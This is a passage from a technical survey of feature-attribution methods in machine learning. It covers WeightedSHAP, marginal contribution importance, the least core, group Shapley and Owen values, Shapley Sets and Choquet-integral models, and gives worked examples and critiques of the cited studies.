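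The weights on orders usually come from the analyst's knowledge of the subject. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then allowed only orders in which age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, because the first four can influence the rest but not the reverse. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but received the largest score under this rule, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The rule credits sex with the information it carries about marital status, occupation and working hours. That is the right answer if the question is about everything a feature predicts, but not if it is about direct use of the feature. These weights could not have been learned from the data, because correlations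 alone do not determine which feature comes first.

### How WeightedSHAP chooses its weights

WeightedSHAP does choose its weights from data. It explains one prediction at a time, in four steps.

1. The value function is the model's expected prediction under conditional removal. To estimate it, Kwon and Zou train a surrogate, a small neural network that receives an input with some features masked and learns to predict the original model's output.
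2. The algorithm draws random orders of the features, records the marginal contributions along each order, and averages them by context size. This gives the profile of every feature.
3. It calculates a semivalue for each of a short list of candidate weightings. The candidates include the feature on its own, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and a range of weightings from the Beta family, which lean towards small or large contexts to different degrees. At one extreme, the average context contains about 6% of the other features, and at the other about 97%. (Kwon and Zou give the number of candidates as 13, although their appendix lists 12.)
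4. It ranks the features by the absolute size of their scores under each candidate, measures how good each ranking is, and keeps the best candidate. The user decides what "good" means by supplying a utility function.

The last step is cheap. On a fraud-detection dataset, estimating the profiles took 20.7 seconds per prediction and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

"Learned" can also refer to parts of such a method other than the weights. The surrogate network, for example, is learned, but it only estimates v. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) trains a network to output weighted Shapley values directly, which takes 1.42 seconds for 1,000 images. The network learns to calculate the scores quickly, but the weightings come from a preset list of eight. Learning the weights changes what a score measures, while learning an estimator changes only how quickly and accurately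 the score is calculated.

### What the recovery error rewards

Kwon and Zou's own choice of utility is based on the prediction recovery error. Reveal the features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and after each step compare the expected prediction with the actual one. The sum of the gaps is the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP:

AUP = the sum, for k = 1 to d, of |f(x) − v(the k top-ranked features)|

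A low AUP means that a few top features are enough to come close to the prediction. WeightedSHAP picks the candidate with the lowest AUP.

This choice can change the ranking of features, as an example with three features shows. Suppose we explain the model f = x₁·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0. Features 1 and 2 each have the profile (0, 0.5, 1), because each contributes only when the other is present. Feature 3 has the profile (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With equal weights, the scores are the Shapley values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With context weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which favour small contexts, the scores are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.4, so feature 3 moves from last to first. These scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1.4.

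The recovery errors for the two rankings are:

| Ranking | After one feature | After two | After three | Total (AUP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

If these were the only two candidates, selecting by AUP would give the Shapley weights. A user who can show only one feature, and therefore minimizes the error after one step, would select the other weights and report that feature 3 matters most. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so the learned weights depend on the metric and can't be used to choose it.

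The metric also depends only on the ranking. Every weighting for which 0.5·w₁ + w₂ is above 0.4 ranks features 1 and 2 ahead of feature 3 and has an AUP of 1.8. This group includes both the Shapley value, which gives feature 1 a score of 0.5, and leave-one-out, which gives it a score of 1. Kwon and Zou's printed algorithm breaks ties by choosing the last tied candidate in the list. The size of a WeightedSHAP score can therefore depend on the order in which the candidates are listed, so only the ranking is worth interpreting.

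For the same reason, learned weights do not reliably separate AND from OR. A weighting that favours large contexts can separate them, because it gives features higher scores in AND than in OR. But the two features in each model are interchangeable, so both rankings have the same AUP, and AUP cannot be used to choose one weighting over another.

### Simulations and tabular data

Kwon and Zou's main simulation has 100 features, each pair with a correlation of 0.6. The outcome depends directly on the first 20. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 cases and explained its predictions for 100 new cases.

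| Method | AUP (lower is better) | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Estimation error may be a reason to mix context sizes. Leave-one-out gave better rankings than the Shapley value but was the hardest of the three to estimate. Weighting large contexts more heavily, without relying on a single size, can keep much of the information and reduce the noise.

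Part of the large fall from 1.49 to 0.77 comes from how the weights were chosen. The 100 cases were new to the model, but the algorithm chose the weights for each case using the AUP for that same case. Picking the best of a dozen candidates for each case will give a lower average than using any single candidate throughout, even if none of them is better in general. A comparison with the best single weighting for all 100 cases would show how much of the fall comes from choosing case by case.

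Kwon and Zou also say that the Shapley value "fails" to select the more influential feature in some simple cases, a claim that depends on defining influence by AUP. One of their examples is the model 1.5·x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean zero and variance one and their correlation is 0.6. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, the model predicts −0.5. The expected prediction is 2.1 given only x₁, an error of 2.6, and −3.8 given only x₂, an error of 3.3. By this measure x₁ is more influential, but the Shapley values are 2.7 for x₁ and −3.2 for x₂, which ranks x₂ first by absolute value.

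The Shapley value does not seem wrong here. In the model's own sum, x₁ contributes 1.5 and x₂ contributes −2. Someone who knew neither feature would expect a prediction of 0 and be wrong by only 0.5, so revealing either feature alone makes the guess worse. AUP ranks x₁ higher because revealing it alone produces a smaller error than revealing x₂ alone. That is a reasonable criterion for choosing which single feature to disclose, but a strange definition of what drove the prediction.

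The tests on real data are more persuasive, because some of them use a measure other than the one the algorithm minimized. Kwon and Zou trained gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets, after adding artificial features that were correlated with the real ones. They then revealed the features in ranked order and compared the resulting predictions with the true outcomes. On data about aerofoil noise, ten features ranked by WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking never reached. On the fraud data, 14 features ranked by WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995, and the Shapley ranking always stayed below this. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, and 1 is perfect. WeightedSHAP also performed better than the Shapley value, or at least comparably, with linear models and on four more classification datasets. These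 tests still favour the same kind of ranking as AUP does, where a few features together predict well, so they show that the advantage carries over to related tasks.

### Judging a method by what it optimizes

An obvious objection is that WeightedSHAP wins by construction. The Shapley value is one of the candidates, so the winner's AUP cannot be higher than the Shapley value's. Kwon and Zou state this as a guarantee. They reply that there is "no agreed-upon metric" for evaluating feature scores and that different users want different things. They conclude that a method should adapt to the user's purpose, whereas the Shapley value is the same for every purpose.

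The reply's premise is well supported. Gevaert and Saeys point to studies in which quality metrics disagree about which explanation is best. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found the same disagreement about context weights in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, which compared nine Beta weightings on decision trees using two standard metrics, insertion and deletion. Insertion measures how high the model's output is as features are added from the top of the ranking, and deletion measures how low it is when only the bottom of the ranking remains. The weighting that did best on insertion often did not do best on deletion.

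But if the right weights depend on the user's purpose, as in this reply, then a WeightedSHAP score is evidence about which features serve that purpose, and the claim that the Shapley value is "suboptimal" holds only for a named metric. A paper that reports WeightedSHAP scores without the utility function omits part of their definition. The method suits a user with a definite task, such as showing a doctor the five measurements that best reproduce a risk estimate, and the objection has little force in that case. The objection is stronger when someone presents the ranking as a discovery about the model.

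WeightedSHAP is also limited by its short list of candidate weightings. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured insertion on 12 datasets and compared several methods with the best of the ten Beta weightings that Kwon and Zou use. The Banzhaf value, which involves no learning, beat the best Beta weighting on eight of the datasets. No method was best on every dataset, but the scores that were best on most of them are not semivalues. They came from fitting a sum of single-feature scores to v with a penalty that weighs large errors more heavily than least squares does.

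### What a global version would need

WeightedSHAP is a local method, and averaging its scores over a dataset doesn't give a good global explanation. The algorithm may use leave-one-out scores for one patient and the effect of each feature on its own for the next. The average would then mix different measures, and a feature could rank high because of the weights that happened to be selected for each patient.

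Using the same weights for everybody would fix that problem, but positive and negative scores would still cancel when averaged, as SHAP scores do. Under conditional removal, every marginal contribution averages to zero over the dataset, so every semivalue with fixed weights does too. The analyst would have to drop the signs or start from a global value function, such as the model's accuracy with only the features in S.

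With a global value function, the rest is straightforward in principle, because each feature has one profile for the whole dataset and there is one set of weights and one utility to maximize. The analyst should choose the weights on one part of the data and report the utility on another, or the result will look better than it is. Even then, the scores would describe how useful the features are under the chosen utility, and the analyst would need to report the weights alongside them.

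### Taking the best context

Marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI, is already global. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, score each feature by its largest marginal contribution over all contexts, in effect giving a context weight of 1 to the context where that contribution is largest. Their value function is the predictive power of the best model that uses only the features in S, so MCI describes the world rather than a particular model. They have in mind a biologist who wants to know which genes are related to a disease.

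They argue against using the Shapley value for this purpose because of how it treats duplicate features. Suppose that an outcome occurs when x₁ is on and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is on. All three are independent coin flips, and v(S) is the information in S about the outcome, in bits. The Shapley values are 0.65 for x₁ and 0.15 for each of the others. If the data also contains three exact copies of x₁, then x₁ and its copies each get 0.15, while x₂ and x₃ rise to 0.18 and become the top features. Similarly, a biologist who measures several proteins from the same mechanism because it looks important would make each protein look less important.

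MCI gives 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to each of the others, with or without the copies. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI is the only score with three properties: it is at least as large as the feature's leave-one-out contribution, it never rises when other features are removed from the dataset, and it is the smallest score with both of those properties. The second property is reasonable for a biologist, since a gene's role may show only when the data include another gene, but less reasonable for someone deciding which tests to pay for, who gains nothing from a second copy.

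Taking the maximum also has drawbacks. The scores in the example add up to 1.25, although all the features together provide only 0.95 bits. AND and OR are again indistinguishable, since the larger number in each profile is 1. When v is estimated from a limited sample, the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a feature with many possible contexts can look important by chance.

### Letting the weights depend on the members of a context

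A semivalue gives all contexts of the same size the same weight. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a wider family, probabilistic values, in which the weight can depend on exactly which features are present. In TreeGrad-Ranker, these weights can also depend on the model and the input.

The method looks for a set of features that makes the model's output high when only that set is present and low when only the remaining features are. Searching all sets is too slow, so Li and colleagues give each feature a probability of being present, starting at one half. They calculate how the objective changes with each probability, move all the probabilities slightly to improve it, and repeat. A feature's score is the rate at which the objective changes with that feature's probability, averaged over the steps. Each rate is an average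 of the feature's marginal contributions over contexts drawn with the current probabilities and with one minus those probabilities. As the search proceeds, contexts close to the good set and its complement gain weight.

They abandon fixed weights because of a theorem about scores that are linear in v, which include all semivalues. With more than three features, there are always two sets that no test based on the scores can reliably rank on this objective, and in the worst case the test is no better than a coin toss. The theorem doesn't show that such sets are common. In experiments on nine datasets, TreeGrad-Ranker did clearly better than the Beta weightings on insertion and about as well on deletion. Like WeightedSHAP, it explains one prediction at a time and does well on metrics close to its own objective.

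In models without interactions among three or more features, this method returns the Shapley value. The formula uses each context probability together with its reverse, and the two average to one half, so each feature in a pair gets exactly half of the pair's coefficient. AND and OR therefore still get the same scores.

### Constraints instead of weights: the least core

The least core uses no context weights. Its scores must add up to v(all features), with v(no features) taken to be 0. A set of features has a shortfall if its members' scores add up to less than the set's value. The core consists of all assignments of scores with this total that leave no set with a shortfall. If there are none, the least core consists of the assignments that make the largest shortfall as small as possible.

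Nagarajan and colleagues use it to study what they call contextual distractors, features that lower the score of the correct class when added to an otherwise complete image. They put a red marker on every dog image and on 30% of the cat images in a training set, then trained an image classifier. On cat images, the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when most of the cat was visible. On most of 100 cat images, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

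The same happened with natural images. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already showed most of the stove lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, while its least core value was 0.85. The researchers had kept only regions that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so these cases show how the methods differ but not how often the difference matters in practice.

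The difference arises because the least core requires the features other than the distractor to receive, together, at least their own value minus the permitted shortfall. The distractor can therefore receive at most its leave-one-out contribution plus that shortfall, however helpful it was in smaller contexts. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that moving a semivalue's weight towards larger contexts narrows the gap when the feature's average contribution falls as the context grows. They also warn against putting all the weight on the largest context, because a feature may give real support in small contexts that leave-one-out ignores. The least core takes every set into account, but its result for a distractor depends mostly on the full image, so an analyst who cares about partly hidden objects may prefer the Shapley value.

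Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, apply the idea globally. They define v(S) as the variance of the predictions when every feature outside S is fixed at a baseline value. For each feature, they report the range of scores that the core or least core allows. They also report the nucleolus, a single set of scores that minimizes the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on. In a model of mobile phone prices, the mean absolute SHAP values fell outside the core because ratings, storage and battery together accounted for more of the variance than their combined scores gave them.

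They also prove that the nucleolus equals the Shapley value whenever there are no interactions among three or more features. With such interactions, the two can differ. In a forecasting model for retail orders with 15 features, the scores differed by up to 0.19 of the total variance. An approximation with coefficients only for single features and pairs predicted v well on new feature sets (R² of about 0.90), but its estimate of the nucleolus was still off by about 0.18. Adding a limited number of three-feature coefficients reduced the error to 0.02.

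The ranges are more informative than the points. For AND at (1, 1), any split of the 1 between the two features is in the core, so each feature's range runs from 0 to 1. For OR, the core is empty and the least core contains only the equal split, with a shortfall of 1/2 for each feature. The nucleolus gives 1/2 to every feature in both models, but the ranges differ. In the three-feature model x₁·x₂ + 0.4·x₃, the core fixes the score of feature 3 at 0.4 and allows any nonnegative split of a credit of 1 between features 1 and 2.

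## Whether a group's weight can be divided among its members

In the last example, the core determines the joint credit of features 1 and 2 but not each feature's share. Many methods similarly produce a weight for a group of features, and that weight by itself implies very little about each member.

Consider three models of on/off features, x₁·x₂·x₃, x₁·x₃ and x₂·x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1) with absent features set to 0. If the analyst always adds or removes features 1 and 2 together, only four feature sets occur: no features, the group {1, 2}, feature 3, and all three. In all three models, v is 0 for the first three sets and 1 for the last, so any weight calculated from these values is the same for each model. But the first model uses both members of the group, the second uses only feature 1 and the third uses only feature 2, so a group can have a large weight even when one of its members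 has no effect on the output.

To learn anything about the members, the analyst needs values of v for sets that include some members of the group but not others, and a rule for turning those values into shares.

### Three rules for one group

Three rules for assigning credit to groups of features are in common use. The group-as-player value treats the group as a single feature and calculates its Shapley value. The second rule adds up the members' ordinary Shapley values. The third, the Owen value, divides credit among the groups and then among each group's members. To calculate it, features are added one group at a time, with the groups in random order and the members of each group in random order. Each feature's score is its average marginal contribution when it is added.

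In the model x₁·x₂·x₃, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the last feature is added, so that feature gets all the credit. If features 1 and 2 count as one player, they come last half the time and get 1/2. If all three features are added separately, each comes last a third of the time, so features 1 and 2 together get 2/3. Under the Owen value, feature 1 comes last only if its group comes after feature 3 and it comes after feature 2, which happens a quarter of the time.

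| Rule | Group {1, 2} | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group as one player | 1/2 | no score | no score | 1/2 |
| Sum of members | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three features play the same role in this model, but under the Owen value feature 3 gets twice as much as each of the others because it has a group to itself. If the analyst groups features 2 and 3 instead, the scores become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Feature 3 loses half its score even though the model, the input and v are unchanged. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such scores for people who explain models, warns that values from different groupings are not comparable, because a new grouping creates a new game.

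The interaction coefficients show when the choice of rule matters. Take a coefficient m(T) on a set of t features, q of which belong to the group, and suppose that the features outside the group remain separate. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, give the share of m(T) that the group receives:

- as one player, 1/(t − q + 1), because the group competes with t − q other features to arrive last
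- as a sum of members, q/t, because each member gets an equal part of the coefficient

The two shares are equal when the group contains just one feature of T or all of them. If it contains at least two but not all, the group gets a smaller share as one player than its members get separately. The smallest example is a product of three features. The rules therefore agree on every model whose interactions involve at most two features, such as one made of curves and pair surfaces, and the Owen value then also equals the Shapley value.

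Kępczyński and Skibski also prove that group versions of the familiar axioms (linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and two technical conditions) do not determine these shares. The axioms allow any nonnegative share for each combination of t and q, except that a coefficient on a single feature must go entirely to that feature. Choosing one rule therefore requires another axiom.

### Equal treatment of features or of groups

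Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, propose such an axiom and prove that it singles out the sum of members. Their groups consist of training data, and v is the performance of a model trained on that data. The groups belong to owners who expect payment, and under the group-as-player value an owner can earn more by splitting a dataset among several nominal owners, which the paper calls a "shell company attack". The same effect appears in the product model, where splitting features 2 and 3 into two players raises their combined share from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers feature 1's share from 1/2 to 1/3, although feature 1 has not changed.

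The additional axiom, called faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same however the rest of the data is grouped. (This is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to a model.) Only the sum of the members' values satisfies all the axioms. A short proof compares a grouping in which S is a group and every other item is separate with one in which all items are separate. The values add up to the same total in both because of efficiency, and each item outside S has the same value in both because of faithfulness. The value of S must therefore equal the sum of the values its members have when separate. The other axioms make those separate values Shapley values.

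This argument uses only the value of each set, so it holds for features as well as for training data. It conflicts with the group-as-player value over how to apply symmetry. In the product model, the group {1, 2} and feature 3 are interchangeable, since neither has any value without the other. If symmetry applies to groups, the group and feature 3 must each get 1/2. If it applies to features, each feature must get 1/3, and faithfulness then gives the group 2/3, so no faithful rule can satisfy both forms of symmetry. Lee and colleagues avoid a contradiction by requiring symmetry only between groups of equal size whose members match one for one. The Owen value keeps symmetry between groups and within each group, but gives up faithfulness and equal treatment of features in different groups.

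Which requirement is more reasonable depends on where the groups come from. Analysts choose how to group features, so a lender that wanted a sensitive feature to look minor could lower its group-as-player value by splitting up the features around it, as happened to feature 1 above. Using the sum of members prevents this. But a single blood test may return six numbers at once. Nobody will ever have only some of them, so there is no reason to average over contexts where some are known and others are missing. The group-as-player value suits that case well, and there is usually no need to divide it.

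### Groups that do not interact

The rules also agree if no interaction involves features from different groups. Each coefficient then belongs to a single group, and that group receives all of it whether the group counts as one player or its total is the sum of its members' shares.

Harel, Gilad-Bachrach and Obolski (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, recommend giving scores only to groups of this kind, which they call separable sets. A set S is separable if, for every feature set T,

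v(T) = v(the part of T inside S) + v(the part of T outside S)

There is provably a single finest way to divide the features into separable sets. For each of these sets, the Shapley value, the leave-one-out value, the value of the set on its own and MCI (the largest marginal contribution over all contexts) are equal.

Harel and colleagues offer this as a remedy for two inconsistencies they prove for single features. The first concerns the step from local to global scores. If the global v is the average of the local v's, and the global scores must likewise be the averages of the local scores, then the scoring rule has to be linear in v, and MCI is not. In their example, two features have MCI scores of 1 and 2 for one case and 1 and 1 for another, which average to 1 and 1.5. Applying MCI to the averaged v gives 0.5 and 1. This is a problem for MCI and the axioms that lead to it, but not for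 the Shapley value, which is linear.

The second inconsistency also affects the Shapley value. It arises from three requirements that seem reasonable: an unused feature gets a score of zero, some feature gets a non-zero score if v is not zero everywhere, and a perfect model gives the same scores as the data. Suppose that two features are exact copies of each other and of the outcome, and that one perfect model uses only the first copy while another uses only the second. The first two requirements force the models to have different scores, but the third requires both sets of scores to equal those of the data. The third requirement causes the inconsistency, because the data do not determine which copy a model uses.

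Scoring the two copies as one set removes the contradiction only for some value functions. If v measures the information in the features, the copies overlap and form one separable set. With marginal removal, each model's v assigns all the value to the copy that the model uses and none to the other. The copies are then already separable as single features, and the two models still disagree. Harel and colleagues' claim that such copies always end up in the same set is therefore too strong.

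Their example of a misleading score is a better argument for groups. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher has data on gum and earache but not on smoking. Earache alone is unrelated to cancer, but among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache helps predict cancer once gum chewing is known. A separate score for earache could lead the researcher to think that earaches are a warning sign of cancer. As a separable set, gum and earache get a single score, so there is no earache score to misread.

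### Finding the groups by splitting the model

Harel and colleagues give no method for finding separable sets, but *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) does, and its groups follow the same principle. The algorithm takes two sets of features, A and B, and checks whether adding A to B changes v by the same amount as adding A to nothing. If the two changes differ by more than a threshold, the sets interact, and the algorithm splits B in half and repeats the check until it finds the individual features that interact with A, which it then merges with A. For n features, the number of checks grows only in proportion to n·log n. Each final group gets the value v(group) − v(no features), which equals its group-as-player value.

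For the model x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0, every feature has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair {x₂, x₃}. Sivill and Flach consider the Shapley Sets result closer to the model's behaviour because changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. This is true of the model here, but a group value of 2 does not imply it. As with the earlier AND and OR models, replacing the product with an OR leaves both sets of scores unchanged, but switching off x₂ alone then has no effect.

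In a simulation with seven independent features and three known formulas, Shapley Sets had an average error of zero, while the errors of the Shapley value ranged from 0.34 to 1.14. The zero error confirms that the algorithm found the right groups. The other errors are less informative, because Sivill and Flach defined the correct score of each feature as the value of its whole group. For 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the correct score is 2 for each feature, so the Shapley values of 1 and 1 count as errors even though they add up to the output.

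A test with a duplicate feature is fairer to both methods. Sivill and Flach trained boosted trees on data from a linear formula, then added a copy of one feature and trained again. With conditional removal, the average error of the Shapley value rose from 0.073 to 0.150, because some of the original feature's credit went to the copy. The error for Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074.

Groups can become too large to be useful. For x₁·x₂·x₃, Shapley Sets returns one group with a value of 1, and Sivill and Flach acknowledge that this explains little. Chains of interactions also enlarge groups. In x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₃·x₄, features 1 and 4 never interact, but all four features belong to one group. A large neural network, or any model under conditional removal with correlated data, may have no separable sets smaller than the full feature set. The number of groups then depends on the threshold,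 and Sivill and Flach found that with conditional removal the groups varied widely under their usual setting.

### Counting what a group's removal destroys

Kępczyński and Skibski propose another group value, the Union Shapley value, to measure what would be lost without the group. The group's members are removed from the game one at a time, in any order, and the Union Shapley value is the sum of the Shapley values that each member has just before its removal. In terms of coefficients, it is the sum of m(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain at least one member of the group, so each interaction counts once however many of its features the group contains.

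In the model x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄, with all features on, the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3} both get 1, whether each group is treated as a single player or its members' Shapley values are added. But removing features 1 and 3 makes both products zero, while removing 1 and 2 makes only one zero. The Union Shapley value reflects this difference, giving 1 to {1, 3} and 1/2 to {1, 2}. It also gives the pair of features 1/2 in the two-feature AND model and 3/2 in the OR model, while the other rules give 1 in both.

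This number is not a share of the output, since it can be 3/2 when the total output is 1. In x₁·x₂·x₃, feature 1 alone, the group {1, 2} and all three features together each have a Union Shapley value of 1/3, because removing feature 1 already reduces the product to zero and removing more features changes nothing. Dividing the 1/3 for {1, 2} by removing its members one at a time would assign all of it to whichever member is removed first and none to the second.

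For questions about removal, there is a good argument that the Union Shapley value is the only consistent choice. Kucharczuk and Skibski (2026), in *Group Vitality Indices*, study measures that rate a node in a network by how much some property of the network changes when the node is removed. They prove that each such measure has exactly one extension to groups that keeps the same form, and that this extension is always the Union Shapley value of a suitable game. They also show that treating a group as one player can mislead. Merging two unimportant nodes at the edge of a network can put the merged node in the middle of a long path, so it looks central although neither original node was.

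### Choosing groups for images

Analysts often choose groups because a single feature, such as one pixel, means little alone. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) calculates Owen values for images using several levels of groups, from large regions down to pixels. The method finds edges in the image, treats the enclosed areas as the first groups, and then merges neighbouring areas if the model's output is similar when it is given each one alone.

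The method was tested on a standard image classifier, using pictures in which people had outlined the main object. The overlap between the method's highlighted area and the outline was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for ordinary SHAP, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On a measure that uses a rectangle around the object, SHAP did better, with 0.61 against 0.47. Both scores measure whether the explanation highlights the object. If the classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation should highlight the water and would score badly on both.

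A weakness of the merging rule is that similar outputs in isolation do not distinguish parts that work together from parts that do nothing. In the product model, each of the three features alone produces an output of 0, and so would a fourth feature that the model ignores.

Zhou and colleagues also argue, mistakenly, that the dummy axiom is unsuitable for images because it gives zero to every pixel in a region that matters only as a whole. If no pixel in the region changed v in any context, adding the pixels one by one would never change v, so the region would contribute nothing either. The better reason to use the Owen value is that the regions mean something to the reader of the explanation. Naudot and colleagues make a similar recommendation for measurements from one sensor or features that naturally belong together, and add that analysts should state why they chose the groups. They point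 out that a group can get a high value because its members produce a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually.

### Groups of risk factors in medicine

In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026) apply group importance to two medical datasets. Because they use generalized additive models, they can define a group's importance without Shapley values. For each patient, they add up the contributions of the group's features and take the absolute value of the total. The group's importance is the average of these absolute values over all patients.

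One model identifies depressive symptoms in 521 people aged 12 to 18, using 154 features in nine groups. Emotional stability was the most important single feature, but five of the nine groups were more important. Life events and trauma was the top group, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Its features are highly correlated, and this type of model divides a shared signal evenly among them, so each one looks minor. Three other methods of ranking groups agreed on the top two but disagreed further down. Tests of reasoning and memory came third here, but seventh in an earlier ranking based on shuffling features.

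The second model predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, using records of 105,336 patients, of whom 0.3% died. A group of community variables, including local income, education, internet access and the share of people living alone, had about eight times the importance of the patient's race, and more importance than age and sex combined. A ranking of single features could have led a hospital to discard all the community variables as negligible. The comparison with race needs more care, because it sets many variables against one. The model also divides shared signals, so some of the information that race and neighbourhood have in common may count towards the community group.

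The individual importances of income, education and the other members also can't be used to divide the group's importance. They add up to at least the group's importance, and often to more, because members can move a patient's prediction in opposite directions. In one simulation, two highly correlated features had opposite effects that nearly cancelled, so the pair was less important than either feature alone. The hip-replacement result therefore supports a claim about the community variables as a group. A claim about local income would need a rule for dividing the group's importance, and the rules above can give different answers for the same model.

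## Models built as weighted sums over feature sets: guarantees and benchmark results

Most of the weights discussed so far come from an analyst who probes a finished model from the outside. A model can instead use weights on feature sets to calculate its predictions, so the explanation consists of quantities the model computes with. The Choquet integral does this with one fixed weight for each feature set, while Sum-of-Parts, a method for neural networks, picks new groups and scores for every input.

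### The Choquet integral

A capacity μ gives a weight to every feature set. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a feature to a set never lowers its weight. A capacity is therefore a value function with extra conditions, but it is part of the model and stays the same for every case.

The Choquet integral uses a capacity to combine feature values between 0 and 1 into one score. Pelegrina and colleagues give the formula. Sort the d values from smallest to largest, call them x₍₁₎ to x₍d₎, and let x₍₀₎ = 0:

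score = the sum, for j = 1 to d, of (x₍ⱼ₎ − x₍ⱼ₋₁₎) × μ(the features in positions j to d)

Suppose a lender rates an applicant's income and guarantor from 0 to 1, with weights μ(1) = μ(2) = 0.2 for each feature alone and μ(1,2) = 1 for both together. An applicant is rated 0.9 on income and 0.4 on guarantor. Both ratings reach 0.4, so the first 0.4 is multiplied by the joint weight of 1. Only income exceeds 0.4, so its remaining 0.5 is multiplied by income's own weight of 0.2. The score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

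The Shapley value of each feature is the average of 0.2 (when it arrives first) and 0.8 (when it arrives second), or 1/2. Someone who took these values as the model's weights would expect a plain average of the ratings, 0.65. Other capacities with the same Shapley values give other scores:

| μ(1) and μ(2) | Shapley values | Score for (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.65 |
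| 0.8 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.80 |

The top row is closer to AND and the bottom row is closer to OR. The pair's interaction coefficient (0.6, 0 and −0.6) reflects this difference, but the Shapley values again do not.

In this model, a feature's Shapley value is exactly the average rate at which the score rises with that feature, taken over all possible inputs with equal weight. With μ(1) = μ(2) = 0.2, the score rises at a rate of 0.2 with the higher rating and 0.8 with the lower one. Each feature is the higher one in half of all possible inputs, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Real applicants may not be spread evenly over those inputs. If income is always their higher rating, the model responds four times as strongly to the guarantor, at an average rate of 0.8, as to income, at 0.2. The equal Shapley values are then misleading about how the model treats the people it scores, even though they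 describe the capacity correctly.

### Learning a capacity from data

Learning a capacity is fairly easy if the feature values are already on a common scale, because the score is then a linear function of the weights μ(S). Standard methods can search for the weights that best fit the data, subject to the rule that adding features to a set never lowers its weight. The difficulty is the number of weights, so analysts usually allow interaction coefficients only for single features and pairs.

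The common scale is a strong assumption because the integral compares a 0.9 on one feature with a 0.4 on another. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (Timonin, 2018) discusses a study that fitted such a model to hotel reviews and used its Shapley values to describe what different groups of travellers care about. This approach assumes that four stars for location mean as much as four stars for cleanliness and that each step between stars is equally large, though there is little evidence for either assumption.

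Learning the scales along with the capacity avoids the assumption, but the weights may then not be unique. When two features do not interact, doubling the weight of one and halving its scale leaves every prediction unchanged. Timonin therefore concludes that statements about importance make sense only within groups of features that interact.

### Shapley Regression for a rare disease

Yes/no features mostly avoid the problem of scale. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect activated PI3Kδ syndrome (APDS), a genetic immune disorder that affects an estimated one or two people per million. The data, from a Paris hospital, covered 29 patients with APDS and 193 similar patients without it. Software read the clinical notes and recorded which of 2,563 phenotypes (symptoms, signs and conditions) each patient had.

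Shapley Regression is logistic regression with a Choquet integral in place of the usual weighted sum. It drops the rule that larger sets never weigh less, so a phenotype can count against the diagnosis. The researchers allowed interactions between pairs only. Written out, their formula for the log-odds of APDS comes to:

log-odds = β + the sum of I(i) × xᵢ − ½ × the sum over pairs of I(i,j) × |xᵢ − xⱼ|

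Here β is a constant, I(i) is the Shapley value of phenotype i, and I(i,j) is the interaction between phenotypes i and j. The algorithm fits these numbers directly, so the Shapley values need no separate estimation afterwards. The fit uses ridge regularization, which penalizes large coefficients.

The researchers split the patients into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Sensitivity is the share of APDS patients that a model finds, specificity is the share of other patients that it rules out, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

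| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
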